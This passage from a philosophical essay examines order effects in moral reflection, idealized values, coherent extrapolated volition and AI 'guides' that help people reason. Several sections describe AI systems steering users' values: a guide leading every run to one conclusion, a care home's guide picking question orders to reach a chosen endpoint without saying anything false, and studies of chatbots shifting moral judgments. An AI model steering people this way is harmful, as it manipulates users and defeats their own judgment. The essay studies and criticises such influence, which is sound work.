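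In another test, the model was untrained and had four worked examples in its prompt. Order then changed only 2.1 percent of verdicts, but the model did worse on framing, accepting the user's in 29 percent of posts. The examples did reduce its tendency to side with the storyteller, to 26.8 percent.

The increase from 5.2 to 7.5 percent is small, and it comes from one small model that scored its own answers. A larger model's scores for the same answers also showed an increase, but the two sets of scores often differed on individual posts. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size. The increase with worked examples is much larger.

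The improvement in order effects was narrow, too. Training made the model's verdicts on cases steadier, but when it judged which of two arguments was better, swapping them changed its preference in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent before training. A guide has to do both tasks, since it comments on cases and compares reasons for keeping one judgment or another. A company that tested only the verdicts would miss the increase.

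### When every run ends in the same place

A guide could score perfectly on the 40-run test by leading every conversation to A. It might propose the same principle each time, raise only the conflicts that support that principle, and keep arguing until Elif agreed. Every pair of runs would then match, within and across orders, but this wouldn't show that Elif's own judgments lead to A.

Comparing guides would help to reveal whether a person's endpoint depends on the guide. Suppose one guide brings the simulated Elif to A in all 20 runs and another brings her to B in all 20. Neither guide's results vary between runs, but her endpoint depends entirely on which guide she gets. The two chatbots that Lyu and colleagues tested moved similar people in different directions, though much less completely. A company that tests only its own guide cannot detect this kind of dependence, however many runs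 it does.

Another check is to change the starting judgments. If Elif had been nearly certain of Distance at the start, a guide that works from her judgments should usually bring her to B. If she still ends at A every time, the guide is probably ignoring what she believes. New information, such as evidence that the charity wastes most of its money, should also affect what she thinks she should do. Reaching the same endpoint in different orders counts in a guide's favor only if the endpoint also changes when her judgments or the facts change.

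A guide could pass these checks and still lead people to its own view on questions where their starting judgments are weak. Researchers could compare its users with people who work through the same conflicts on paper, and ask both groups about the cases again some weeks later. If the guide's users all reach A while those working alone split between A and B, the guide has produced some of the agreement. This alone would not show that the guide did anything wrong, because it may have given its users good reasons that the others missed.

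## Whether several endpoints can all be a person's idealized values

Even if a guide works from Ana's own judgments, gives her good reasons and pushes no view of its own, her reflections could still reach different endpoints.

In this invented case, Ana now has to tell the care home what to say when her father asks where his wife is. She runs a hundred long simulated reflections on fifty questions, and nobody can find a mistake in any of the reflections. All hundred agree on forty-nine questions, including that staff must not ignore her father or sedate him to stop him asking, and that nobody may lie to him about his money. They reach three different answers on the remaining question, which is what the carer should say when he asks about his wife.

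| Endpoint | Runs | Best answer | Also acceptable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 45 | Say she is on her way | Ask him about her | Tell him she has died |
| Truth | 30 | Tell him gently that she has died | Ask him about her | Say she is on her way |
| Tact | 25 | Ask him about her | Tell him gently that she has died | Say she is on her way |

One argument concludes that there is no fact about which of these is what Ana values on reflection:

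1. A person's idealized values are whatever she would value after a proper reflection.
2. Several reflections are equally proper, and their results conflict.
3. Nothing apart from these reflections selects one of them.
4. So where the results conflict, there is no fact about which of them are her idealized values.

The conclusion covers only the points of conflict, so it doesn't affect Ana's other forty-nine judgments. The argument also depends on what "a proper reflection" means. If one proper reflection is enough to establish an idealized value, Ana's idealized values contradict each other, because the carer's lie is both acceptable and wrong. If every proper reflection has to agree, she has no idealized value about the lie. Pluralists about reflective equilibrium would say she is justified in holding whichever view she reaches, but that doesn't mean she would have reached the same view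 by another route.

### What full information can settle

Philosophers have tested the idea behind the first premise mostly in theories about what is good for a person. On a full-information theory, something is good for you if you would want it for yourself once you fully understood your options. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill and counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Rawls among its later defenders. The idea is appealing because someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still be better off eating some. Ana's question is about her father's treatment, not her own good, but in both cases the judge is a better-informed version of the person.

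David Enoch asks why we should consult this better-informed person. We check a watch's batteries because there is a right time, which the watch might get wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to check. Similarly, if Ana's judgment on reflection makes an answer right for her, there is no independent answer that better reflection could bring her closer to.

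Sobel replies that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. In a careful test of ice cream flavors, people arrive equally hungry, cleanse their palates so that leftover toothpaste doesn't spoil the first flavor, and taste the flavors in varying orders. The test can be set up this way without anyone knowing in advance which flavor people ought to like.

That seems a good answer to Enoch, and it treats order effects as something a good procedure removes. But it works for ice cream because the taster stays the same person throughout. Connie Rosati argues that choosing between lives is different. In her example, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her work, someone compares a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life, and a judge who could become both sorts might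 have no character of her own left on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that we would care what such a judge wanted for us, because a person without empathy may be unmoved by the wishes of an adviser who has it.

Sobel raised a related problem in his 1994 attack on full-information theories. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of that attack, distinguishes two ways for the judge to experience all the possible lives. She could live them one after another, or live each with no memory of the others. If Ana spent a year caring for people with dementia and then a year as a patient whose family deceived her, the first year would change her before the second began. Reversing the years might produce a different judge. Wiping her memory in between would prevent this, but it would leave two verdicts from two different women, which somebody would have to combine.

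Defenders have tried to make the judge's task easier. According to the outline, Stephen Campbell would have her compare lives in pairs and settle for a rough ranking, and Anton Tupa denies that she has to adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky questions whether living a life makes anyone a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he says, he would think heroin a great idea, but that is no reason to give him any. He would rather use his current values to assess the experience from outside. This avoids the problem of which life comes first, but it requires a person's current values to be settled enough to judge by, and Ana's are not settled on what the carer should say.

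A person also has to learn facts in some form, even if she never lives another life. Ana could learn about dementia from a table of outcomes or from a film of one man's evenings. Both could be accurate and complete yet move her in different directions. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, also criticized full-information theories, focusing on Brandt's version.

Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that the ideal judge is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the theory could use a weaker standard, on which a person is fully informed when she knows everything she is capable of knowing. This revision is sensible, and Ana might recognize the resulting judge as herself. But it makes the second premise more plausible, because if Ana can take in only so much, what she learns first may affect what she can learn later.

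### Whether the reflections are equally good

In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith raises the possibility that people who eventually read the same books and have the same experiences could still end up with very different values because they did so in a different order. Ordinary life is often like this. You might meet someone who loves the Stoics and is about to start a job in another state, so you move there with her, read Seneca and make friends with her libertarian friends.

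Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes near-ideal conditions for reflection, which one might hope would remove these accidents. You live in a comfortable house by a lake, with unlimited time and a superintelligent AI adviser. You can run experiments on simulated copies of yourself, for example to learn what you would value if you had read one philosopher before another.

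Even there, somebody has to make many choices. If Ana reflects alone for years, loneliness may affect her conclusions. If she has company, she may start to care what her companions think of her. Without competition for status, she might think more carefully, or she might drift toward values that could never motivate her in everyday life. While the outside world is on pause, her father isn't asking for his wife, so the question may lose the urgency that made her care about it. None of these options is clearly a mistake. Gloor also lists order as an influence and mentions that a person may grow more attached to her principles each time she reaches an equilibrium, a mechanism much like the one in the suit example.

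Nobody has shown that ideal reflections would diverge. The experiments on order lasted only minutes or weeks, and Ana's simulated copies might share a mistake that nobody has noticed. She could also reconsider everything in several other orders and correct for what she found, although she would then need a way to combine the results. Still, the premise needs only one question on which two faultless reflections differ, and it would be surprising if there were none.

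### Choosing the procedure

If there were a basis for choosing one procedure as the right one, it wouldn't matter that the others led to different endpoints. Carlsmith considers whether that basis could come from outside the person's attitudes, from her actual attitudes, or from the attitudes she would have after idealization.

Full information is the best candidate for an outside standard, since someone who has it isn't missing any facts. But the facts don't determine how much weight she should give to a simple principle when it conflicts with a firm judgment about a case. If Ana can't learn what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, it is hard to see how she could learn it from the rest. She could borrow standards from science, where simple theories have often turned out to be true, but simple moral theories have no such record if there is no independent moral truth.

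A mind with full information would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. This being can explain their appeal only by saying that they are a bit like happiness and somewhat analogous to abstract jazz. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has become an alien. If a dog were enhanced in the same way, we wouldn't ask the resulting being whether to put the original dog down, and it isn't obvious why people should be different.

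We could let Ana's actual attitudes decide by using whichever procedure she now prefers. However, she may be as torn about procedures as she is about the carer, or her preference may depend on something as trivial as what she had for breakfast. This approach also puts her preference beyond criticism. But if she favors a procedure that gives a lot of weight to simplicity, and then learns that it would lead her to give up something she loves, she may reasonably start to doubt the procedure.

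Using the procedure Ana would choose after idealization is circular, because we would first have to know how to idealize her. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting rule is the one the best voting rule would select. Her endorsement of the procedure after going through it isn't enough either, since a victim of brainwashing might say the same. Adding checks doesn't end the problem. If ten copies of Ana spend a thousand years checking each step, one can still ask why not use a hundred copies and a million years.

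The voting comparison can be taken literally, because some proposals do use a vote. In the same comments, Yudkowsky says the best model so far for combining many informed versions of one person is a parliament, an idea he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ana could give each endpoint one delegate for every run that reached it and let the delegates vote.

- If the answer with the most first choices wins, the carer says that his wife is on her way.
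- If the answer with the fewest first choices drops out and its delegates switch to their next choice, telling him the truth wins by 55 votes to 45.
- If the answers compete in pairs, asking him about her wins, by 55 to 45 against the lie and by 70 to 30 against the truth.

Each answer wins under some reasonable rule. The delegate counts are also open to dispute, because they depend on which paths Ana chose to simulate. A hundred runs with more questions about doctors might have given Truth the most delegates. So a parliament can produce an answer only after somebody has chosen its rules, and Ana's hundred reflections don't determine what those rules should be.

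### Coherent extrapolated volition

An AI system that acts on someone's idealized values needs a way to act when those values diverge. In an early proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a very powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up longer together and were closer to who they wish they were. The AI would then act where those wishes agree.

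Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. Harder questions require longer extrapolations, and Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with them. Spread means the result is random or impossible to predict. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

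Ana's split of 45, 30 and 25 is an example of spread, which can arise in two ways. If Ana would reach Truth in the end and we merely lack the computing power to find out, there is a fact about her idealized values that we don't know. If her endpoint instead depends on which question happens to come first, and neither order is better, more computing power won't help, and only this kind of spread supports the argument about indeterminacy.

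Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where the future depends on decisions people haven't yet made. If spread and muddle are too great, a young system should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecake, but not to fill everybody's life with it.

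He wrote these rules for humanity as a whole, but a guide could apply something similar to one person. Ana objects to the lie in 55 of her runs and to the truth in 45, but she never objects to asking her father about his wife. A guide that gave more weight to objections than to first choices would suggest asking him, although Ana favors that option in the fewest runs.

Yudkowsky demoted the rules about agreement within two days of writing them. He decided that they belonged mainly to the world that might result, and that building compromise into the starting procedure could make that procedure too hard to replace with a better one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still has the AI act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree.

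He also sees that the starting procedure might matter, because different reasonable definitions of what people want could lead to different final definitions, each the best by its own standard. He suggests examining the whole range to see if one stands out. If several are satisfactory, he accepts any of them, so long as the world it leads to is a nice place to live.

This relaxed attitude makes sense if people today would be happy with any of the results. It is harder to maintain when people who reached different endpoints would condemn each other's answers. Leaving the options open isn't always possible, either. For example, Ana's father will ask again tonight, and the carer will have to say something.

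### Convergence and agreement

Ana's three endpoints may be provisional, and longer reflections might converge. If she believes this, she should keep reflecting and treat tonight's instructions as temporary. But she can only hope for convergence, because further arguments could also make the runs disagree on the forty-nine questions where they now agree. We also can't ask what reflections approach as they get longer until we say which kind of reflection we mean, which brings back the problem of choosing a procedure.

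A more modest reply is that Ana's idealized values consist of whatever all the endpoints share, and are indeterminate about the rest. Many useful concepts work this way. Some people are definitely bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs it takes not to be. Carlsmith points out that hardly any of his possible idealized selves would want to devote their lives to eating bricks, so that would be a mistake whichever of them he listens to. One commenter on *Against utilitarianism* takes a similar view of full-information theories, arguing that if some informed versions of you prefer one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable, and a good theory shouldn't rank them.

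Sedating her father to keep him quiet would be wrong by the standards of every version of Ana. The versions disagree about the best thing for the carer to say, but they all accept asking him about his wife, so Ana can choose that without going against any of them. She is lucky that they share an acceptable option. If the versions that ended at Truth had regarded changing the subject as another kind of deception, no answer would have been acceptable to all of them.

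How much agreement we require also matters, and a majority isn't enough. Ana can repair her original three judgments by dropping any one of them, so each judgment is kept at two of the three endpoints. If we keep whatever most endpoints accept, we keep all three judgments and the contradiction she started with.

Unanimity avoids this, because judgments that all appear together at one consistent endpoint must be consistent with each other. But under this rule, the more paths Ana explores, the less she would definitely value. If a judgment has a 1 percent chance of dropping out in any given run, it has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of surviving a hundred independent runs and almost no chance of surviving a thousand.

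She could compromise by accepting only judgments that appear at more than a threshold share of the endpoints. If three judgments can't all be true, every endpoint leaves out at least one of them, so they can't all appear at more than two thirds of the endpoints. A threshold above two thirds therefore rules out a contradiction among three judgments, but ruling out one among ten requires a threshold above 90 percent. Even then, the percentages depend on which reflections count and how often each kind appears in the sample. Agreement among endpoints is a good reason for confidence when the reflections are varied, but we can't use it to decide which reflections to include.

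### Values that are not fully there to find

Gloor goes further and doubts that idealized values are always there for us to discover. A person's values are under-defined if all the facts about her don't identify a unique set of values as hers. Values can be more or less under-defined. By a simple count, Ana's are only slightly under-defined, since her runs agree on forty-nine questions out of fifty. But under-definedness matters most when it affects what someone does, and Ana faces the one question her runs disagree on every evening.

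On this view, under-defined values are a problem mainly for someone who would have reflected differently had she known her values might be under-defined, and they are not a failure of reason. Ana might have avoided forming any opinion about the carer because she assumed that enough reflection would reveal the answer. If she now learns that it may not, she could be indifferent among the three endpoints, or one could appeal to her much more than the others. Gloor compares this to athletic fitness. Marathon runners and sprinters are both fit, and someone can train hard for a marathon without thinking that sprinters have made a mistake.

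It is hard to know when to apply this. Gloor pictures the possible moral views as a landscape partly hidden by fog. Several hills suggest several defensible views, but they could also be the foothills of one mountain farther back. A hundred runs that end in three places would look the same in either case. And if Ana knows her values are under-defined but feels no pull toward any of the endpoints, she still doesn't know what to tell the care home.

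Carlsmith answers that Ana may have to choose. He distinguishes passive from active ethics, terms he borrows from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A passive Ana tries to conform to what a better-informed Ana would decide. But the better-informed Ana faces the same question, and if she also asks what an informed Ana would decide, nobody ever decides. At some point, one of them has to decide without a further standard to follow.

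Ana can therefore treat her endpoints as advice she is free to reject. If she chooses to have the carer tell the truth, she is partly deciding what kind of daughter to be, rather than predicting what she would value on reflection. On this view, she could reject the lie even if all hundred runs had ended at Comfort. Carlsmith mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply refuse to follow that self.

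This fits how hard decisions often feel, and it differs from tossing a coin because Ana need not be indifferent between the options. But Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice avoids being arbitrary. People wanted to consult an idealized self because they thought their present values could be mistaken. If Ana's choice creates the standard, it is hard to say how that choice could be mistaken. She also chooses on a particular evening, after a particular conversation, so the order of the guide's questions may influence her choice just as it influenced the endpoints.

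### Realism and the watches

A moral realist, who believes in moral facts that don't depend on anybody's attitudes, can reject the argument's first premise. On this view, Ana's reflections are evidence of what is right but don't determine it. To return to Enoch's watch example, if three watches disagree, there is still a correct time, and if they agree, they may all be slow. So convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting the right answer. The right answer also needn't be the same for everyone. One could think that there are right and wrong ways for Ana in particular to reflect, and that she could reach a stable endpoint by a wrong one.

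If there is one correct answer about what is best to say, at least 55 of the hundred runs got it wrong, since the largest group has only 45. Ana should then lower her confidence in all three endpoints and look for the mistake. But nobody could find one, and the realist has to explain what Ana could use besides more reflection. A realist can reasonably say that some truths are beyond our reach, but that doesn't help Ana much tonight. Rosati also worries that an answer with no connection to what Ana cares about would have no hold on her.

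Not every realist can use this reply. Gloor argues that the only naturalist version of realism with important practical consequences is one that predicts convergence among philosophically sophisticated people. On that version, if faultless reflections kept reaching different conclusions, that would count against realism.

### How much to leave to reflection

Ana might be tempted to conclude that always deferring to reflection is a safe bet. If proper reflections converge, she gains by following them, and if they don't, she loses nothing because every endpoint is as good as any other.

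Gloor accepts this for someone who has no firm view, but not for someone who has. Suppose Ana is already convinced that the carer should tell her father the truth, because he once made her promise never to lie to him. She has thought about the alternatives and understands why other people choose them. In 70 of her hundred runs, she ends up with a different view. If there is no single answer to discover, she loses something she cares about in those runs and gains nothing better by her present standards.

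A rough calculation shows how much depends on her confidence in convergence. Let p be the chance that all proper reflections would eventually agree. If they would, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that her present conviction is wrong and that reflection would correct it. If they wouldn't, she has a 70 percent chance of losing the conviction for no good reason. Assume also that a correction is worth as much to her as a pointless loss costs. Gloor gives some support for this by arguing that moral convictions matter to us for the same reasons whether or not realism is true. Ana should then defer if

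p × 0.5 > (1 − p) × 0.7

which is true only if p is above 58 percent. If she had no conviction to lose, the right-hand side would be zero, and even a small chance of convergence would be enough.

She could protect only her conviction about telling her father the truth and keep an open mind about everything else, including whether she owes strangers the same honesty. Gloor calls strategies of this kind conservative and thinks hardly anyone should be at either extreme. People have good reason to defer more if they suspect that their picture of the options is badly incomplete, and less if they trust neither the setting nor their own resistance to unwanted influence.

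One reader objected that a persuasive argument tomorrow could overturn any conviction formed today, unless people somehow stop themselves from listening. Gloor replied that a conviction is little more than great confidence that you won't change your mind about something important in your life, and that people can hold one and still occasionally change it. That seems right, but it gives convictions a lot of authority regardless of where they came from. Ana's conviction may come from a promise to her father. But if she holds it only because the guide began by asking about her own doctor, protecting it preserves the effect of that first question.

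## Which influences along the path are reasons and which are distortions

The guide's opening question about Ana's own doctor may have led her to conclude that the carer should tell her father the truth. The question may have reminded her how much she would hate being lied to, which is a reason for that conclusion, or it may have swayed her only because it came first. Her endpoint is path dependent either way, but she has grounds to distrust it only in the second case.

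### Four causes of a different endpoint

Ana can make her original three judgments consistent by giving up any one of them. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide which. The toss gives her no reason to prefer the pair she keeps, but she had as much support for that pair as for any other, so her endpoint is no worse than the alternatives, though she can't claim it is better. The harm comes later, if she forgets about the toss. In the suit example, Elif became surer of each judgment that survived a conflict. If Ana becomes surer of a judgment because she kept it after the toss, and then uses it to overrule something she had better grounds for, she is treating the toss as a reason. A note in the guide's record that she chose by coin toss would prevent most of the harm.

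A reworded question is more troubling. If Ana says that the carer may not "lie to" her father but may "go along with" him, when the facts are the same, at least one of her answers depends on the wording. Any principle she has based on that answer lacks support until she has compared the two descriptions. But the first description may draw her attention to what the carer says and the second to what her father already believes, in which case she learns something from reading both.

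Suppose instead that Ana hears early on that lying to people who can't check what they're told takes advantage of their weakness. This argument is a reason no matter when she hears it. Some of the effect of hearing it early should disappear once she has heard everything else, as with the order effects that turn out to be learning. Any effect that remains is suspect, because she may have read the later arguments more critically once she had a view to defend. She should keep the argument but ask what she would have thought of it if she had heard it last.

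Finally, suppose the care home supplies the guide and sets it up to favor comforting lies, because residents who hear bad news are harder to look after. The guide says nothing false. It asks about the dying friend and about her father's distress, but never about her doctor. Both are reasons, and Ana is right to weigh them. But she can't conclude that the lie is probably best from the fact that everything she considered supports it, because the care home chose what she would consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that even accurate information might manipulate people if it is selectively presented. Still, the lie may be the right answer. If Ana then hears the best case for telling the truth and doesn't change her mind, the care home's motive is no longer much of an objection to her view.

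In all four cases, Ana could repair most of the damage if she knew what had happened. She usually wouldn't know, so a general test would help.

### Influences that would work whatever their content

Carlsmith discusses a test that came out of a conversation with the researcher Carl Shulman. It counts against a method of persuasion if the method would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince you of anything, your new belief shows which speech he chose to give, but it is no evidence that the speech was right.

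In the experiment reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people received advice on a moral dilemma, sometimes with a supporting argument. The advice influenced their judgments with or without the argument, and whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor. The researchers conclude that the dilemma itself explains the influence, rather than the chatbot's ability to argue. Perhaps people facing a hard choice welcome any way out. But following advice without hearing the reasons isn't always a mistake. It makes sense for a patient to do so, for example, as long as the doctor would have advised something else if that had been better for the patient.

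Carlsmith's own counterexample is love of one's home town or family. Someone who grew up elsewhere would have loved a different town, but hardly anyone would call that love brainwashing. The coin toss also fails the test, since it would have reconciled Ana to any of her three options, yet it did her little harm. Carlsmith points out that the usual rationale for the test is that such influences are a poor guide to the truth. People who think there is no moral truth apart from their own idealized values can't use that rationale.

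The test also misses some influences that seem bad, because these can work through a message's content. The result can also depend on whether we apply the test to a single message or to the method behind it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, researchers told a chatbot to make some of people's judgments stricter and others more lenient, and their ratings moved in both directions. Any single argument may have worked because of its content, and would then pass the test. But the same chatbot could push people either way, so its method looks much more like the orator's.

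### The novel and approval beforehand

Another test is whether the person would approve of the influence if she knew about it. Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she learned that it came from wanting to impress a friend. The test works well for the effects of wording. If Ana learned that she had condemned the carer only because the guide used the word "lie", she would probably want to think again.

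It works less well for another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without containing falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would convert her too. She may think of it as brainwashing now, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a more compelling way to live. Her idealized values are egoistic if ideal reflection includes reading the novel, but may be altruistic if it doesn't. She can't easily justify leaving it out, because people who want to be fully informed don't usually avoid books.

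If a person's approval beforehand decides whether an influence is a reason or a distortion, the altruist can refuse to read the novel and keep her values. But a slave owner in 1800 could use the same rule to refuse a former slave's memoir, on the grounds that it turns its readers into abolitionists. The rule protects whatever views a person starts with. Most of us want to say that the memoir would enlighten him and the novel would corrupt her, but we are probably relying on our own views of slavery and egoism, which a test of the process was supposed to do without.

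Approval also depends on how much the person knows in advance. The altruist might agree to read "a well-argued novel with no factual errors", then refuse once she learns where it leads. Similarly, Ana might not object to starting with a question about her doctor until she learns that this will probably make her favor telling her father the truth. If we describe only the process, she may approve one whose result she would hate, but if we also tell her the result, she may veto any conclusion she doesn't already like.

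People can also approve of bad processes. Carlsmith imagines people who would happily choose a way of reflecting that locks in their beliefs before they have learned much.

### Approval afterwards

Perhaps the person should judge the influence once it is over, when she understands it best. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn this idea into a formal condition on AI systems that change people's preferences:

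D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole path, including the system's actions and the person's changing beliefs and preferences, and θ_T is her preferences at the end. D measures her dissatisfaction with the path, judged by those final preferences. It is high if she would prefer some readily available change to the path. ε is the most dissatisfaction the condition allows.

The new egoist meets this condition because she is glad she read the novel. Carlsmith argues that such approval is too easy to get. Someone who comes out of a process with new values will tend to approve of the process, since it led her to pursue what she now thinks worth pursuing. Ana's three endpoints have the same problem. If she ends at Comfort, she is glad that the guide asked about her dying friend, and if she ends at Truth, she is glad that it asked about her doctor. Every path passes the test, so the test can't help her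 choose between them.

There is some evidence that people approve of influences they have reason to worry about. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common severe type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

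A thumbs-up in a chat window falls far short of considered approval, and Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. They also measured the potential for distortion and mostly couldn't observe whether it happened. Still, the regrets suggest that checking for approval afterwards is more useful for detecting bad influences than for showing that an influence was good. If Ana later feels that her conclusion wasn't really hers, she should look again at how she reached it. If she never feels this, the guide may have been fair, or it may have distorted her thinking too thoroughly for her to notice. Regret can also mislead her. If she has the carer tell the truth and her father weeps all night, she may wish she had never reflected, even if nothing was wrong with the reflection.

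A stricter version would ask the Anas who ended up elsewhere. If the Anas who reached Truth and Tact both agree that the one who reached Comfort heard a fair range of considerations, their agreement is stronger evidence of fairness than her own approval, because they have no stake in her conclusion. But this version requires simulated copies of Ana, and they might all overlook a question that the guide never asked any of them.

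### Small steps that ratify one another

In a reply to Carlsmith, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that we shouldn't accept just any process that approves of itself. He hopes to avoid the problem by taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". Ana would make one modest improvement, such as getting a month's rest from looking after her father, instead of jumping to a vastly better-informed version of herself. The rested Ana would then decide what to improve next. Each version would only have to trust the one after it, rather than a distant and alien self.

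This is most attractive when a person's present situation is clearly bad for thinking. Christiano's examples are people busy fending off a catastrophe or competing with one another. He expects the simple version of the method to lose its value after a few steps, once it has fixed the most urgent and obvious problems. People would still face hard questions about which further improvements are best.

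He adds that even the simplest steps involve value judgments. A person isn't a single coherent entity, and different ways of improving her could balance her conflicting desires differently. He thinks this is easier to see in groups, where early steps can change who holds power, but that it also matters for individuals.

A simple invented model shows how that could happen. Ana's desires for honesty and for kindness start with 50 points of influence each. Each session with the guide moves 5 points from one to the other, and the desire with more points determines the next session's topic. Ana agrees to a first session about her doctor because it seems harmless, and honesty moves ahead by 55 to 45. The next session is therefore about patients' rights, and the balance becomes 60 to 40. After ten sessions, honesty has all 100 points. If the first session had been about the dying friend, kindness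 would have ended up with all of them. Ana approved each step just before she took it, but at the start she would have rejected either result.

She could stop the drift by requiring every earlier Ana, including the original, to approve each step. But this brings back the problem with requiring approval beforehand, since the slave owner's original self would never allow him to become an abolitionist.

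Kanwal and Tran suggest limiting how much a system may influence someone. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as talking to a human tutor, and limit both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over time. As written, the limit at each moment restricts how far the person can be from the baseline, however slowly she gets there, though they describe it as a limit on speed. If the baseline stays at 50 points and the limit is 20, Ana's sessions would have to stop once honesty reached 70.

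But the formula uses averages. If a coin toss chooses the first session, honesty ends with 100 points in half the runs and 0 in the other half. The average is 50, the same as the baseline, so the measured influence is zero even though every run ends at an extreme. A cap on distance also limits good changes as much as bad ones. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge part of this, saying that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves something like addiction or discrimination.

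### When the guide can foresee the endpoint

So far, nobody except the care home has chosen where Ana ends up. Of her hundred simulated reflections, 25 ended at Tact and the rest at Comfort or Truth. Suppose that these differences come entirely from the order of the questions, and that the guide can predict her answers well enough to know where each order leads. If it picks an order at random, she has a 25 percent chance of ending at Tact, but if it deliberately picks an order that leads there, she is certain to. The guide can do this without saying anything false, using a loaded word or leaving out a question, because every order contains the same fair questions.

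Rare endpoints matter much more when someone chooses the path. If only one order in a thousand led Ana to decide that staff should never speak to her father about his wife, a guide that simulated 3,000 random orders would still have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of finding at least one that did. We might reasonably ignore an endpoint this rare if the order is random, but not if the guide chooses the order and has a reason to want that result.

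The test from Carlsmith's conversation with Shulman is better at revealing the problem if we apply it to the guide's whole method. Testing the questions one at a time won't reveal it, and neither will asking Ana afterwards whether she approves. Suppose Ana had started out somewhat more attached to honesty. The care home's guide would have looked for a different order of questions and probably still brought her to Comfort. Her endpoint therefore depends much less on her own judgments than it seems to, which makes it poor evidence of what she values on reflection. But the guide can only choose among endpoints that her own answers make reachable. If every order led to Truth, the care home would need another method to bring her to Comfort.

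Several philosophical accounts of manipulation fit this case at least partly. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. Ana sees every question but not the orderings the guide rejected. Telling her about them would help but might not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are manipulative even though the target usually notices them. A guide that openly favored Comfort could still wear Ana down by describing her father's tears every evening.

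Moti Gorin's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, comes closer. He argues that manipulators deliberately fail to track reasons, and can do so without bypassing anyone's rationality. The encyclopedia replies that there are many kinds of reasons, and that we need to know which ones a manipulator fails to track. Ana's case makes this harder because her own reasons can support any of the three endpoints, so the care home could say that it merely helped her find one of them. A better way to apply Gorin's idea is to ask whether the guide's aim depended on her reasons. The guide would have aimed for Comfort even if her reasons had been different.

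Foresight is a problem even for a guide with no goal of its own. Once it can predict that starting with the doctor leads to Truth and starting with the dying friend leads to Comfort, it chooses an endpoint whenever it chooses the first question. It could choose at random, which would put Ana in a situation much like the coin toss, where nobody picked her endpoint for her. It could also tell her where each order leads and let her decide, but then she would more or less be choosing the endpoint directly, and the questions would contribute little.

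Limiting a guide to the user's own principles doesn't remove this power. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) warn that an assistant that only tells users how to follow principles they already hold could become an echo chamber. Its designers would also have to exclude some principles, such as maximizing other people's suffering, and deciding which to exclude is itself a moral stance. Ana's principles also conflict, so the assistant would still have to decide which one to apply first. Galatolo and colleagues prefer a Socratic assistant, which gives a person all the considerations she needs and leaves the decision to her. That would prevent the care home's guide from leaving out the doctor, but the guide would still have to present the considerations in some order.

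### Teachers, books and friends

An obvious reply is that every teacher, author and friend also influences us through the order in which they present things. A novelist decides which character we meet first, and a philosophy lecturer decides whether to teach the Switch trolley case before Push. If this is harmless when people do it, it is hard to see why an AI guide should not do it.

People who defend nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, make a similar argument. Doctors have to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and if they give both, one has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a story about Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, so he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't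 excuse the deliberate bump.

This shows that people can't justify exploiting an influence merely by pointing out that some influence was unavoidable. It doesn't show that choosing an order on purpose is wrong. Jones could also have used the crush to push a child clear of the closing doors, so the chooser's aim matters. A teacher who puts easy cases before hard ones wants students to understand the hard ones, and a good teacher is pleased when a student then argues for the opposite conclusion.

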